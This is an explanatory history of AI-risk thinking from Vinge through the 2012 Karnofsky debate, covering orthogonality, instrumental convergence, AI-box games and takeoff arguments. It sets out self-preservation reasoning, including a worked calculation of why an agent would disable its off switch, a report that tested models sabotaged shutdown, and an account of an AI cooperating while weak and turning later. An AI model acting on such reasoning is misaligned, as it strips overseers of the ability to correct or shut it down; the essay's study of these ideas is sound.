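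This argument assumes that whoever builds the machine benefits from it. If the first superhuman machine would ruin its makers, a government that understood this would have no reason to race. Vinge did not discuss this point. Perhaps the best answer on his behalf is that the danger would stay uncertain until the end, while each small step towards such a machine would be clearly profitable.

Vinge still thought people could influence how the singularity began. He hoped that "intelligence amplification", making people more capable through better tools and networks, would be a safer route. He suggested, for instance, letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. But by the end of the paper he could not say that it was safer. One reader had warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might be kinder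 than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

### The extropians and the debate of 1998

Vinge had committed readers on the extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991. Many of its members were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Robin Hanson, who had worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist, joined the list when it opened. Nick Bostrom joined in 1995, while he was a student. Eliezer Yudkowsky took part as a teenager. He had already read a passage by Vinge about machines more intelligent than people and immediately decided to spend his life on the subject.

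Members talked about the singularity constantly, but Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in up to 1,500 words each. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and anyone could then join a two-week debate on the list. Hanson had invited Good, Minsky and Moravec, but none contributed, so the discussion was mostly among futurists and science fiction writers.

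In his own comment, Hanson disputed that intelligent machines would lead to ever faster improvement. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones get harder. For decades computers had made engineers more productive, yet chips had kept improving at the same pace because designing them had become harder too. In the arithmetic of Good's explosion, that steady pace corresponds to r = 1, where each redesign takes as long as the last. The example is only a partial test, since the engineers had better tools but were no more intelligent themselves.

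Max More, a leading extropian, doubted that machines as intelligent as people would quickly produce something much more intelligent, because however fast they thought, they would have to wait for experiments and for the slower people they worked with. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but agreed that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and said he hoped for one. He most feared a fast transition during an arms race. He imagined two countries that each believed the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently. They would spy on each other with better and better technology, and take enormous risks in the final hours.

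Vinge also suggested how people could tell whether the singularity was coming. If programmers kept specifying every step, he expected large systems to keep failing, however good the hardware became. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was likely. The neural networks that took off in 2012 fit the second description fairly well. But Vinge called his suggestion speculation and continued to treat the singularity as one scenario among several. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

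Bostrom complained that people used the word "singularity" for several different claims, including very fast change, the arrival of superintelligence and the impossibility of predicting what follows. He doubted the last claim, and pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought the character of that world would depend mainly on the values that people gave the first superintelligence. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. Giving it such a goal unintentionally would require "a serious mistake". When he returned to the idea in 2003, he replaced the benches with paperclips and took the possibility of such a mistake more seriously.

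Yudkowsky, who was 18 or 19, wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity. If it came down to "Us or Them", he would side with "Them". He reasoned that moral questions probably had true answers, so a superintelligence would discover what was right and act on it. If it exterminated people, he thought, it would have reasons that they would accept if they were intelligent enough to follow them. He therefore thought it would be "a hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals such as serving humans. He admitted that if moral questions had no true answers, he could be "suicidally wrong".

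Vinge strongly sympathised with this but distrusted his own reaction. He remarked that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true. Yudkowsky had told the list that Moravec, Drexler and many others agreed with him about a sudden singularity. Hanson (1998) asked in *Singularity*, a message to the list on 18 September, why he could then find no published and coherent analysis of it.

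### Joy, Kurzweil and de Garis

The concern reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. A 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines, had alarmed him. Joy thought robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology shared a danger that nuclear weapons lacked, because the products of these technologies might copy themselves and a small group could make them without rare materials or large factories.

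Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous. His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States had renounced in 1969, before most countries agreed to ban them. He acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify, and wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

The precedent supports him only in part. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, much as Vinge's argument about competition would predict. Biological weapons are also of limited use to an army and no use to a business, whereas a ban on AI research would have to stop people from doing something that was already making them money.

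John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, replied that Joy had imagined technology advancing while society stood still. They argued that laws, markets and public opposition would change its course. This is a good answer to a threat that develops over decades, but it is less convincing for machines that act faster than people can respond, which had been Wiener's worry. Kurzweil objected that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, where less responsible people would continue it. He accepted narrow bans, for instance on tiny machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

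Kurzweil was the best-known optimist. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), an imaginary reader asks him whether humanity is risking its survival for the benefits of AI, and he answers, "Yeah, basically." Burden and colleagues note his later predictions that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of technological progress and that the singularity would arrive in 2045. He worried less than Vinge about control because he expected people to become part of the new intelligence. But if machines on their own improved much faster than people with implants, those people would be hardly safer than anyone else.

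Hugo de Garis designed artificial brains from evolved circuits. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a war between "Cosmists", who would want to build godlike machines called artilects, and "Terrans", who would fight to prevent it. He thought the war could kill billions of people late in the 21st century, but he continued his research. His forecast requires a long public argument before the machines exist, so that both sides have time to form and arm themselves. Vinge, by contrast, thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it.

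### From building AI to making it safe

In 2000 Yudkowsky still wanted someone to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. In May he discussed founding an organisation to do it with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, and on 27 July the three established the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the purpose on SIAI's tax forms until 2006 as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant that the AI's goals would stay beneficial to humans as it improved itself. In 2001 SIAI also began to develop a programming language, Flare, to help build this AI.

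SIAI therefore planned for safety from the beginning, but as a feature of a machine it would build itself. The institute later concentrated on the dangers of advanced AI and stopped trying to hurry its arrival, though Burden and colleagues write that it is not clear exactly when.

The change probably took several years. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which removed the main support for his 1998 position. His 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates his change of plan to late 2002, when he realised he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet." He had avoided saying it partly because he would have lost so much status among people who hoped to build AI. SIAI cancelled Flare in 2003, which fits this date. But in April of that year he was still telling supporters that the institute needed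 bright programmers, and it did not change the purpose on its tax forms until 2007.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected to the essay. He thought that working out how to make AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI. If SIAI insisted on finishing the safety work first, he argued, someone else would probably build powerful AI before it did, and SIAI's work would then be unlikely to affect the future. He preferred to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", even if that safety was far from complete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Yudkowsky replied that friendliness depended on an AI's whole design, so nobody could add it to a finished machine.

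Some invented numbers show what the disagreement turns on.

| Team's approach | Chance that it finishes first | Chance that its AI is safe | Chance that a rival's AI is safe | Overall chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Hurried | 40% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Careful, and rivals learn from it | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |

Legg is narrowly right about the first two rows, where the team should hurry. His objection leaves out the third row, where a team that will probably lose the race can still do good if the winner uses its work. But the team has to publish that work first. Yudkowsky and his colleagues worked on technical problems from 2005 to 2007 but released almost none of the results, partly because they didn't want to speed up AGI development.

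### A very small field

The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and soon attracted its most important early donor, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Between December 2005 and February 2006, Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000. This was a milestone for SIAI, but the sum was small compared with its ambitions. In 2002 Yudkowsky had suggested that a serious project to enhance human intelligence would need at least $100 million a year to get started.

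SIAI's staff was also small. It announced its first executive director, Tyler Emerson, in 2004, nearly four years after it was founded, and its advocacy director that year was a volunteer. Under Emerson, SIAI started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran from 2006 to 2012 and introduced technologists and wealthy donors to the subject. Luke Muehlhauser, who took over in 2011, reported that SIAI had more peer-reviewed papers due to appear in 2012 than it had published in the previous eleven years. Hanson's 1998 question about the lack of published analysis therefore remained largely fair for more than a decade, at least for SIAI.

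By July 2022, Open Philanthropy alone had given the institute, by then called MIRI, more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Bostrom took a more academic route. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism more respectable than it was on the extropians list. In 2005 he became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to human survival and other large questions about the future. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that it was the only other major research institute that focused on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential).

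Yudkowsky tried to recruit people by teaching them to think better. He believed that humanity might get only one attempt at a self-improving AI, so people would have to predict the problems instead of learning from failures. From 2006 to 2009 he wrote almost daily about reasoning, bias and AI on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Hanson had started. In 2009 these essays became the foundation of a new site, *Less Wrong*, where readers could publish their own work. Within a year, discussions there had led to a workshop on decision theory.

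The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge followed in 2012, although *Timeline of AI safety* gives its launch as 2013. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also gave money to SIAI. Rees had no sympathy with the movement's style. In 2003 he had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity with the Christian belief in the Rapture.

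### Did the movement's roots shape its fears?

Others had made the religious comparison before Rees. In the 1998 debate, the novelist David Brin placed Vinge in a long tradition of bright people who hoped to reach a higher state of existence, first through prayer and later through science. He said such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society. Vinge replied that he had probably entered the field because he hoped logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs", and that any thinker who denied having biases was deceiving himself.

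Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest version of this case in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil, de Garis and others repeated the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, whose authors felt trapped in a flawed world and a weak body and expected a new world soon, in which they would have perfect bodies or none. He also thought these promises helped researchers win prestige and funding. Journalists drew the comparison with religion too, sometimes too quickly. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer mentions Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines alongside a geneticist's belief in the resurrection. He also admits that a 2008 interview went badly because he wrongly took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

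The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and rationalism. They traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argued that people who promise utopia through AGI and people who warn of extinction make the same assumptions, and that both groups have encouraged a race to build AGI and drawn attention away from people whom AI already harms.

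The history of SIAI supports part of this. Its founders believed that superintelligence could end in disaster, and for years they responded by trying to build a superintelligence themselves. Someone without transhumanist hopes might have concluded, as Joy did, that nobody should build one. But those hopes explain the movement's enthusiasm better than its fear. In 1998, when Yudkowsky was most devoted to the singularity, he was willing to see humanity replaced. He began to worry about control when he stopped believing that a superintelligence would be good.

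People who defend the concern usually reply that an argument's origin does not settle whether it is sound. Wiener based his argument on checkers programs, and a reader can check the reasoning without knowing his hopes for the future. There is also some evidence that people outside the movement reached similar conclusions. The American judge Richard Posner discussed the risks of AGI at some length in *Catastrophe* (2004), and *Timeline of AI safety* quotes MIRI's judgement that his analysis appeared independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. MIRI had an interest in finding such independence, but it also pointed out where Posner differed. He worried that machines would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species", which is closer to Čapek's robots than to Bostrom's park benches.

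The reply works less well for claims that readers have to take on trust. Nobody could derive Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for the singularity from his premises, so it was reasonable to ask whether he wanted it to arrive in his lifetime. The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about neglected harms, because even a sound argument about future machines could take money and attention from people whom existing machines are hurting. Answering that complaint would require comparing the two kinds of harm, and the small organisations of the 2000s spent little time on harms from existing machines.

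## What arguments for and against loss of control were worked out from 2000 to 2013?

Older warnings often combined several claims. Between 2000 and 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and a few others separated them, so that a critic could accept one and reject another. They argued that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction, that people couldn't rely on confining such a machine, and that it might gain power too quickly for anyone to react.

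### Giving a machine the right goals

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected the idea that intelligent machines would rebel out of self-interest. He argued that people are selfish because natural selection acts mainly on individuals, and that a machine would not be selfish unless its designers made it so. He imagined someone punching a young AI in the nose. The AI might calculate that hitting back served one of its goals, but it would have no reason to turn that calculation into an instinct. An instinct would save it about a millisecond and would make it hit back even when doing so defeated its goals.

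On this view, nobody has to restrain an AI that resists control, but safety depends entirely on the AI's goals. Yudkowsky thought force would be useless against an AI that could rewrite its own code. He also expected programmers to make mistakes, so he thought building an AI that wanted to learn what was right and would accept correction was more important than writing a complete list of good and bad actions.

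He discussed an AI that someone asks to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. In 2001 this didn't worry him much. If the AI pursued the proof only as a service to people, killing them would defeat the purpose, and an AI able to rebuild the solar system would be intelligent enough to realize this. He thought the most likely way to cause the disaster was to make the proof an end in itself, which would take "sheer gibbering stupidity".

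Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) was more worried. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he gave the example of programmers who train an AI to make people smile. The AI might then fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The programmers reasonably want people to be happy, but they train the AI on smiles, and the difference becomes serious only when the AI is powerful enough to produce smiles without people.

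The same essay proposed a goal for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagined Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. A helper who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was, and he extended this idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had developed together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

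Such estimates become less reliable the further they get from what people want now, so Yudkowsky designed the AI to prevent things more readily than it promotes them. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake greatly, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it might stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down or call a programmer.

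The plan depends on deciding what counts as developing well. One person might expect to grow wiser by studying science and another by studying scripture, and each might think the other's path leads to error. On an email list that June, Yudkowsky explained that humanity's extrapolated wishes would determine the AI's own code, rather than serve as an outside standard for it to satisfy, and could replace the original procedure with a different one. This reduces the programmers' influence but can't remove it, because the AI would use their procedure to work out which replacement people would want. Yudkowsky didn't consider this the hardest part of the problem, and compared arguing about it to planning the victory party before the revolution.

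Yudkowsky made his case to academic readers in 2008, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom co-edited. The chapter distinguishes programmers who build the AI they intended, but intended the wrong thing, from programmers who intend something good but build an AI that does something else. Yudkowsky criticised a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness in faces and voices, and then make that happiness their basic motive. He thought this could produce an AI that makes tiny pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human faces better than people do, so such pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could see the difference and still pursue whatever its training had made it pursue. In 2012 Hibbard published a note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*.

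In the best-known sentence of his chapter, Yudkowsky explained why a machine might kill people without hating them: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". But he also warned against assuming that a powerful machine will do something merely because it can. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed part of the chapter in their textbook, the leading one on AI. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, they wrote that Yudkowsky wanted designers to build in friendliness from the start.

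Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had already answered the common objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that smiley faces are pointless. His example was a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips. It would judge every option, including a change of goal, by how many paperclips would result. It would refuse to adopt a better goal, because that would mean fewer paperclips. By the same reasoning, a friendly superintelligence would want to stay friendly, just as someone who really cares about you doesn't want to stop caring. Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

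*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) generalized the point about paperclips into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. If the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, then learning more will not by itself give a machine better goals. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a machine might plan brilliantly without the faculty that grasps such truths. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but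 he could still be very good at planning.

Bostrom's definition does to some extent settle the matter in advance, because it leaves out the wisdom that someone might consider part of real intelligence. But a machine that was only superb at planning would be dangerous enough, whatever anyone called it. A more serious limitation is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. It implies that people could build a superintelligence that counts grains of sand, not that they are likely to. Bostrom also thought that such a simple goal would be easier to build in than human values, but this guess about engineering looks weaker for systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing.

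### Resisting correction

Roboticists often answer nervous onlookers' questions about safety with "We can always unplug it!", according to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Steve Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems. Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that a sufficiently advanced machine would try to stop them from unplugging it. His example in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

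In a short talk about the paper, which Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*, he gave the argument in roughly these steps.

1. A robot that can change its own software has a reason to improve it, because a better algorithm will win more games from then on.
2. A bad change could spoil all its future play, so it has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is before it changes anything.
3. It also has a reason to remove inconsistencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste petrol. A theorem in economics says that an agent can avoid such losses only by acting as if it maximised the expected value of some quantity, called its utility.
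4. It will protect its utility function from change, because a future version with another goal would play less chess.
5. It can't play chess when it is switched off, so it will protect itself.
6. More matter, energy and time allow more chess, so it will try to get them.

Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement simply by forbidding it. He argued that an AI system would treat the ban as another obstacle to overcome, and might build a second machine to do the forbidden calculations.

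Yudkowsky had described much of this in 2001 under the name "convergent subgoals". His list included self-improvement and turning human bodies into computing hardware. He didn't consider this "a killer problem", because a subgoal can't override the goal it serves. An AI that cared about people would not dismantle them just because doing so would serve most other goals. Omohundro's conclusion is therefore most worrying if it is difficult to get an AI's goals right.

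Bostrom called the general claim instrumental convergence and stated it more cautiously. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to fill in tax returns, but most do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. He also listed exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises. Software that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. An agent with equally powerful rivals may find it isn't worth trying to acquire more resources.

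A simple calculation illustrates the off-switch argument. Suppose an agent would gain 1 unit a day for 100 days, but there is a 0.5 chance that its operators will switch it off after day 10. It can disable the switch, which would reduce its total by 5 units. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 10 units from the first ten days plus half of the remaining 90, or 55. If it disables the switch, its total is 100 minus 5, or 95. Disabling the switch is better by the agent's own measure whether the units are paperclips, chess games or cured patients.

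Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result.

| Situation | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 55 | 95 |
| The chance of a shutdown is only 0.05 | 95.5 | 95 |
| The agent counts only the first 10 days | 10 | 5 |
| An equally good agent with the same goal takes over after a shutdown | 100 | 95 |
| There is a 0.5 chance that operators catch the attempt and switch the agent off at once | 55 | 45 |

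The example also assumes that the agent knows about the switch, can disable it, and always chooses the option with the highest expected total. Finally, it assumes that the units measure everything the agent cares about. If its goal were instead to do what its operators wanted, their decision to switch it off would be evidence that another 90 days of its work would be harmful.

Some of these reversals are fragile. The risk of getting caught restrains the agent only until it is good enough at avoiding detection. Operators who switch off a faulty agent are also unlikely to replace it with one that has the same fault.

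Omohundro's argument met strong resistance. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members who stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), a research project at Utrecht University, objected in *The fantasies around basic AI drives* that a chess program searches only a space of moves defined by its programmers, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power will improve its chess, but it will never consider disabling its off switch, because that isn't a chess move. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was describing a robot that plans actions in the physical world, including changes to itself. The objection therefore limits which machines his argument covers.

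Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 5*, separated a weak claim, that an AI could develop these drives, from a strong claim that it very probably would. They accepted the weak claim but argued against the strong one, pointing out that people are intelligent but often don't try to become more rational, and that many turn down powerful careers. People's inconsistencies also do them little harm. They may buy a pointless extended warranty, but they don't usually lose money repeatedly to the same trick. An AI in a similar position would have little reason to turn itself into a perfectly consistent maximiser, and might avoid it for fear of losing values that it hadn't yet worked out how to express.

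A commenter replied that people have short lives and need a lot of effort to learn, and that few AIs would face the same limits. This explains some human behaviour, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence about machines. Armstrong and his colleagues still thought the model was useful, as supply and demand curves are to economists. If a designer believes that a particular AI will behave differently, others can ask why.

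Researchers have since tested language models for this kind of behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research, a safety organisation, gave models tasks and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. According to a mailing-list post, *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior*, several advanced models sometimes resisted, and some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of cases. The rate varied with the wording of the instructions.

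Researchers disagree about what this means. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suggested that the models had received conflicting instructions, to complete the task and to accept shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade replied that some models resisted even when the instructions were clear. The behaviour may come from training that rewards models for finishing tasks and getting round obstacles. That would be close to Omohundro's mechanism but would not require the model to value its own survival. The models' sensitivity to wording is evidence against their having the kind of stable goal he imagined. Artificial tests are also hard to interpret because, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026, models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

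### Keeping the machine in a box

If a machine might resist shutdown, its makers could try to run it on an isolated computer and communicate with it only through text. Vinge had argued in 1993 that a machine confined this way would eventually talk its way out. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to show this with a role-play. He played the AI, another person played the gatekeeper, and they exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper would win a small sum for refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky persuaded his first two opponents to release him, although both had said beforehand that no AI could persuade them.

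Bostrom cited these games in 2003 as "preliminary experimental evidence" that confinement could fail, but they are weak evidence. Yudkowsky didn't publish the conversations, so nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing dangerous would escape. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Those losses don't show that confinement is safe either, because a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than he was and would have more time. A gatekeeper with a 99 per cent chance of resisting on any one day would have less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting a year.

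Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined confinement in more detail in "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012). They considered an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Its makers might isolate it physically, reset it after each answer, or set tripwires that shut it down if it misbehaves. But people want to act on the answers, so an oracle with a goal of its own can choose answers that lead them to serve that goal. Even an oracle whose only goal is accuracy has a reason to seek more computing power. The three concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI that could act freely, but still dangerous.

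The philosopher David Chalmers had described a similar problem in 2010. He suggested developing AI inside a simulated world, with no information passing in or out. But people would have to observe the system to learn anything from it, and it could then influence them. In a published reply, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a stricter confinement protocol, but claimed only that it might delay the harm.

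### How much warning would people get?

A dangerous machine would be less of a threat if it developed slowly, because people could learn from its early failures. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, because getting to human level looked much harder than going on from there. In 2001 Yudkowsky had told designers to plan for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, as an engineer designs a bridge to carry far more traffic than anyone expects. This is a sensible safety margin, but it doesn't support his further view that a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

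Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the evidence in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Farming and industry had each made the economy grow many times faster, and Hanson thought intelligent machines might do so again, with output doubling in weeks or months. But he doubted that a single project could start small, keep its discoveries to itself and overtake the rest of the world combined. Firms buy each other's products and copy each other's ideas, so he expected many AI projects to advance together.

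Yudkowsky replied that economic history was a poor guide because the human brain had barely changed during it. Better tools made people more productive but did not change the design of their brains, whereas an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. He also argued from evolution that human brains are larger than those of chimpanzees but built on a similar plan, and that this difference was enough to produce science and cities. Hanson thought much of that success came from people's ability to share and accumulate knowledge, which happens gradually and involves many minds.

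Yudkowsky and Hanson both discussed Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It could modify its own rules of thumb, including the ones it used to find new rules. It designed fleets that won a war-game tournament, but then it ran out of useful improvements. Yudkowsky concluded that Eurisko's improvements had not led to enough further improvements to keep the process going, and that a better design might keep improving. Hanson sympathised with Lenat's own conclusion that a mind mainly needs a great deal of knowledge, which takes a long time to gather.

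Several companies have since reached similar levels of AI capability within months of each other, which fits Hanson's view better. But people still direct AI design, so Yudkowsky's prediction remains untested.

Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), which lays it out as three premises and a conclusion. He used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that person in intelligence as that person is beyond a mouse.

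1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build better ones, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still reject Yudkowsky's idea of a takeoff in hours.

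Chalmers defended premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could in principle copy, and that blind evolution has already produced intelligence. Premise 2 depends on people building AI by a method they can extend. Having children, for instance, produces human-level intelligence without showing anyone how to produce greater intelligence. Premise 3 depends on what he called a proportionality thesis. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it must also be at least about 10 per cent better at designing intelligent machines, and this must stay true in each generation. Good's 1965 paper had left this step unstated. Chalmers stated it and listed ways it could fail, including diminishing returns, but could not show that it was true.

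In a 2012 reply to Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Hanson agreed that minds would probably become far more capable within centuries, but said this followed from simply extrapolating past trends. He thought the conflicts Chalmers described between more and less capable beings were much like ordinary conflicts between generations. In 2009 he had argued for relying on law rather than trying to control what future beings would value. Older people do live safely among younger people who are stronger and hold different opinions, but human generations share an evolved nature and depend on the same institutions, and neither might be true of a new kind of machine.

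### Goertzel and Karnofsky

Ben Goertzel was trying to build AGI and had been SIAI's director of research. In October 2010 he wrote a blog post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The idea was that building advanced AGI without proof of its friendliness would very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel accepted that AGI could be dangerous but said he had never seen a rigorous argument for "very probably".

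He thought such an argument would have to show that most possible minds are indifferent to people, that human values are so fragile that a small error would ruin them, and that takeoff would be too fast for anyone to correct the error. He disputed all three claims. He argued that developers would choose an architecture for human purposes, rather than pick a mind at random, and would teach a young AGI among people, much as parents raise a child. He did not find human values especially fragile, since they have changed a great deal over history without collapsing. He also thought an early AGI would need years of development before it could improve itself quickly, so researchers would learn more about safety by experimenting with simple systems than by theorising in advance.

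Goertzel added in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that a proof of friendliness might be impossible to obtain. It would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness, which is a subtle matter.

Goertzel's opponents could agree that nobody chooses minds at random and still doubt that careful teaching would be enough. Children learn kindness with the help of evolved instincts, and Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2001 that complex instincts don't appear in source code by themselves. An AGI with other goals might also cooperate while it was weak because cooperating served those goals. Bostrom warned in 2012 that such an agent could turn against people as soon as its situation changed, so years of good behaviour would be unreliable evidence that it was safe. These arguments show that Goertzel's approach could fail,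 but they don't establish the high probability of extinction that he had asked his opponents to justify. He was right on that point, because in 2010 the case for near-certain extinction existed mostly in scattered essays.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh offered indirect evidence for the danger. They wrote that critics at conferences kept proposing easy solutions, and that defenders of the argument had found flaws in every one. This is a reason to distrust quick fixes, but it is weaker evidence for the danger itself, because the people who judged the defenders' replies successful were already sympathetic to the argument.

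Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of SIAI on *Less Wrong* in May 2012. He thought its researchers had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but has no goal of getting the driver to follow it. Karnofsky suggested that even a very powerful AI could work this way, calculating which action best served some purpose, explaining the calculation and the alternatives, and leaving people to decide. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action.

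He also argued that tools would be the natural way to develop AI, since programmers like to see what a program recommends before they let it act. Researchers could use good tools to study the safety of agents. He thought it extremely dangerous to run an AI that maximised a "Friendly" goal, even if a brilliant team believed it had proved the design correct, because the theory behind the proof might contain a mistake and nobody could test it safely. Yudkowsky himself expected programmers to make mistakes, which makes this objection hard to dismiss.

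In a reply that June, Yudkowsky said that Google Maps was a misleading example because it solves a simple problem. Drivers nearly always want a short journey, and they can see at a glance whether a route makes sense. A plan for curing cancer might involve thousands of steps that no person could check. To summarise it usefully, the AI would have to predict which consequences people would care about, which would bring back much of the original difficulty. He added that researchers had already studied similar proposals under the name "oracle AI".

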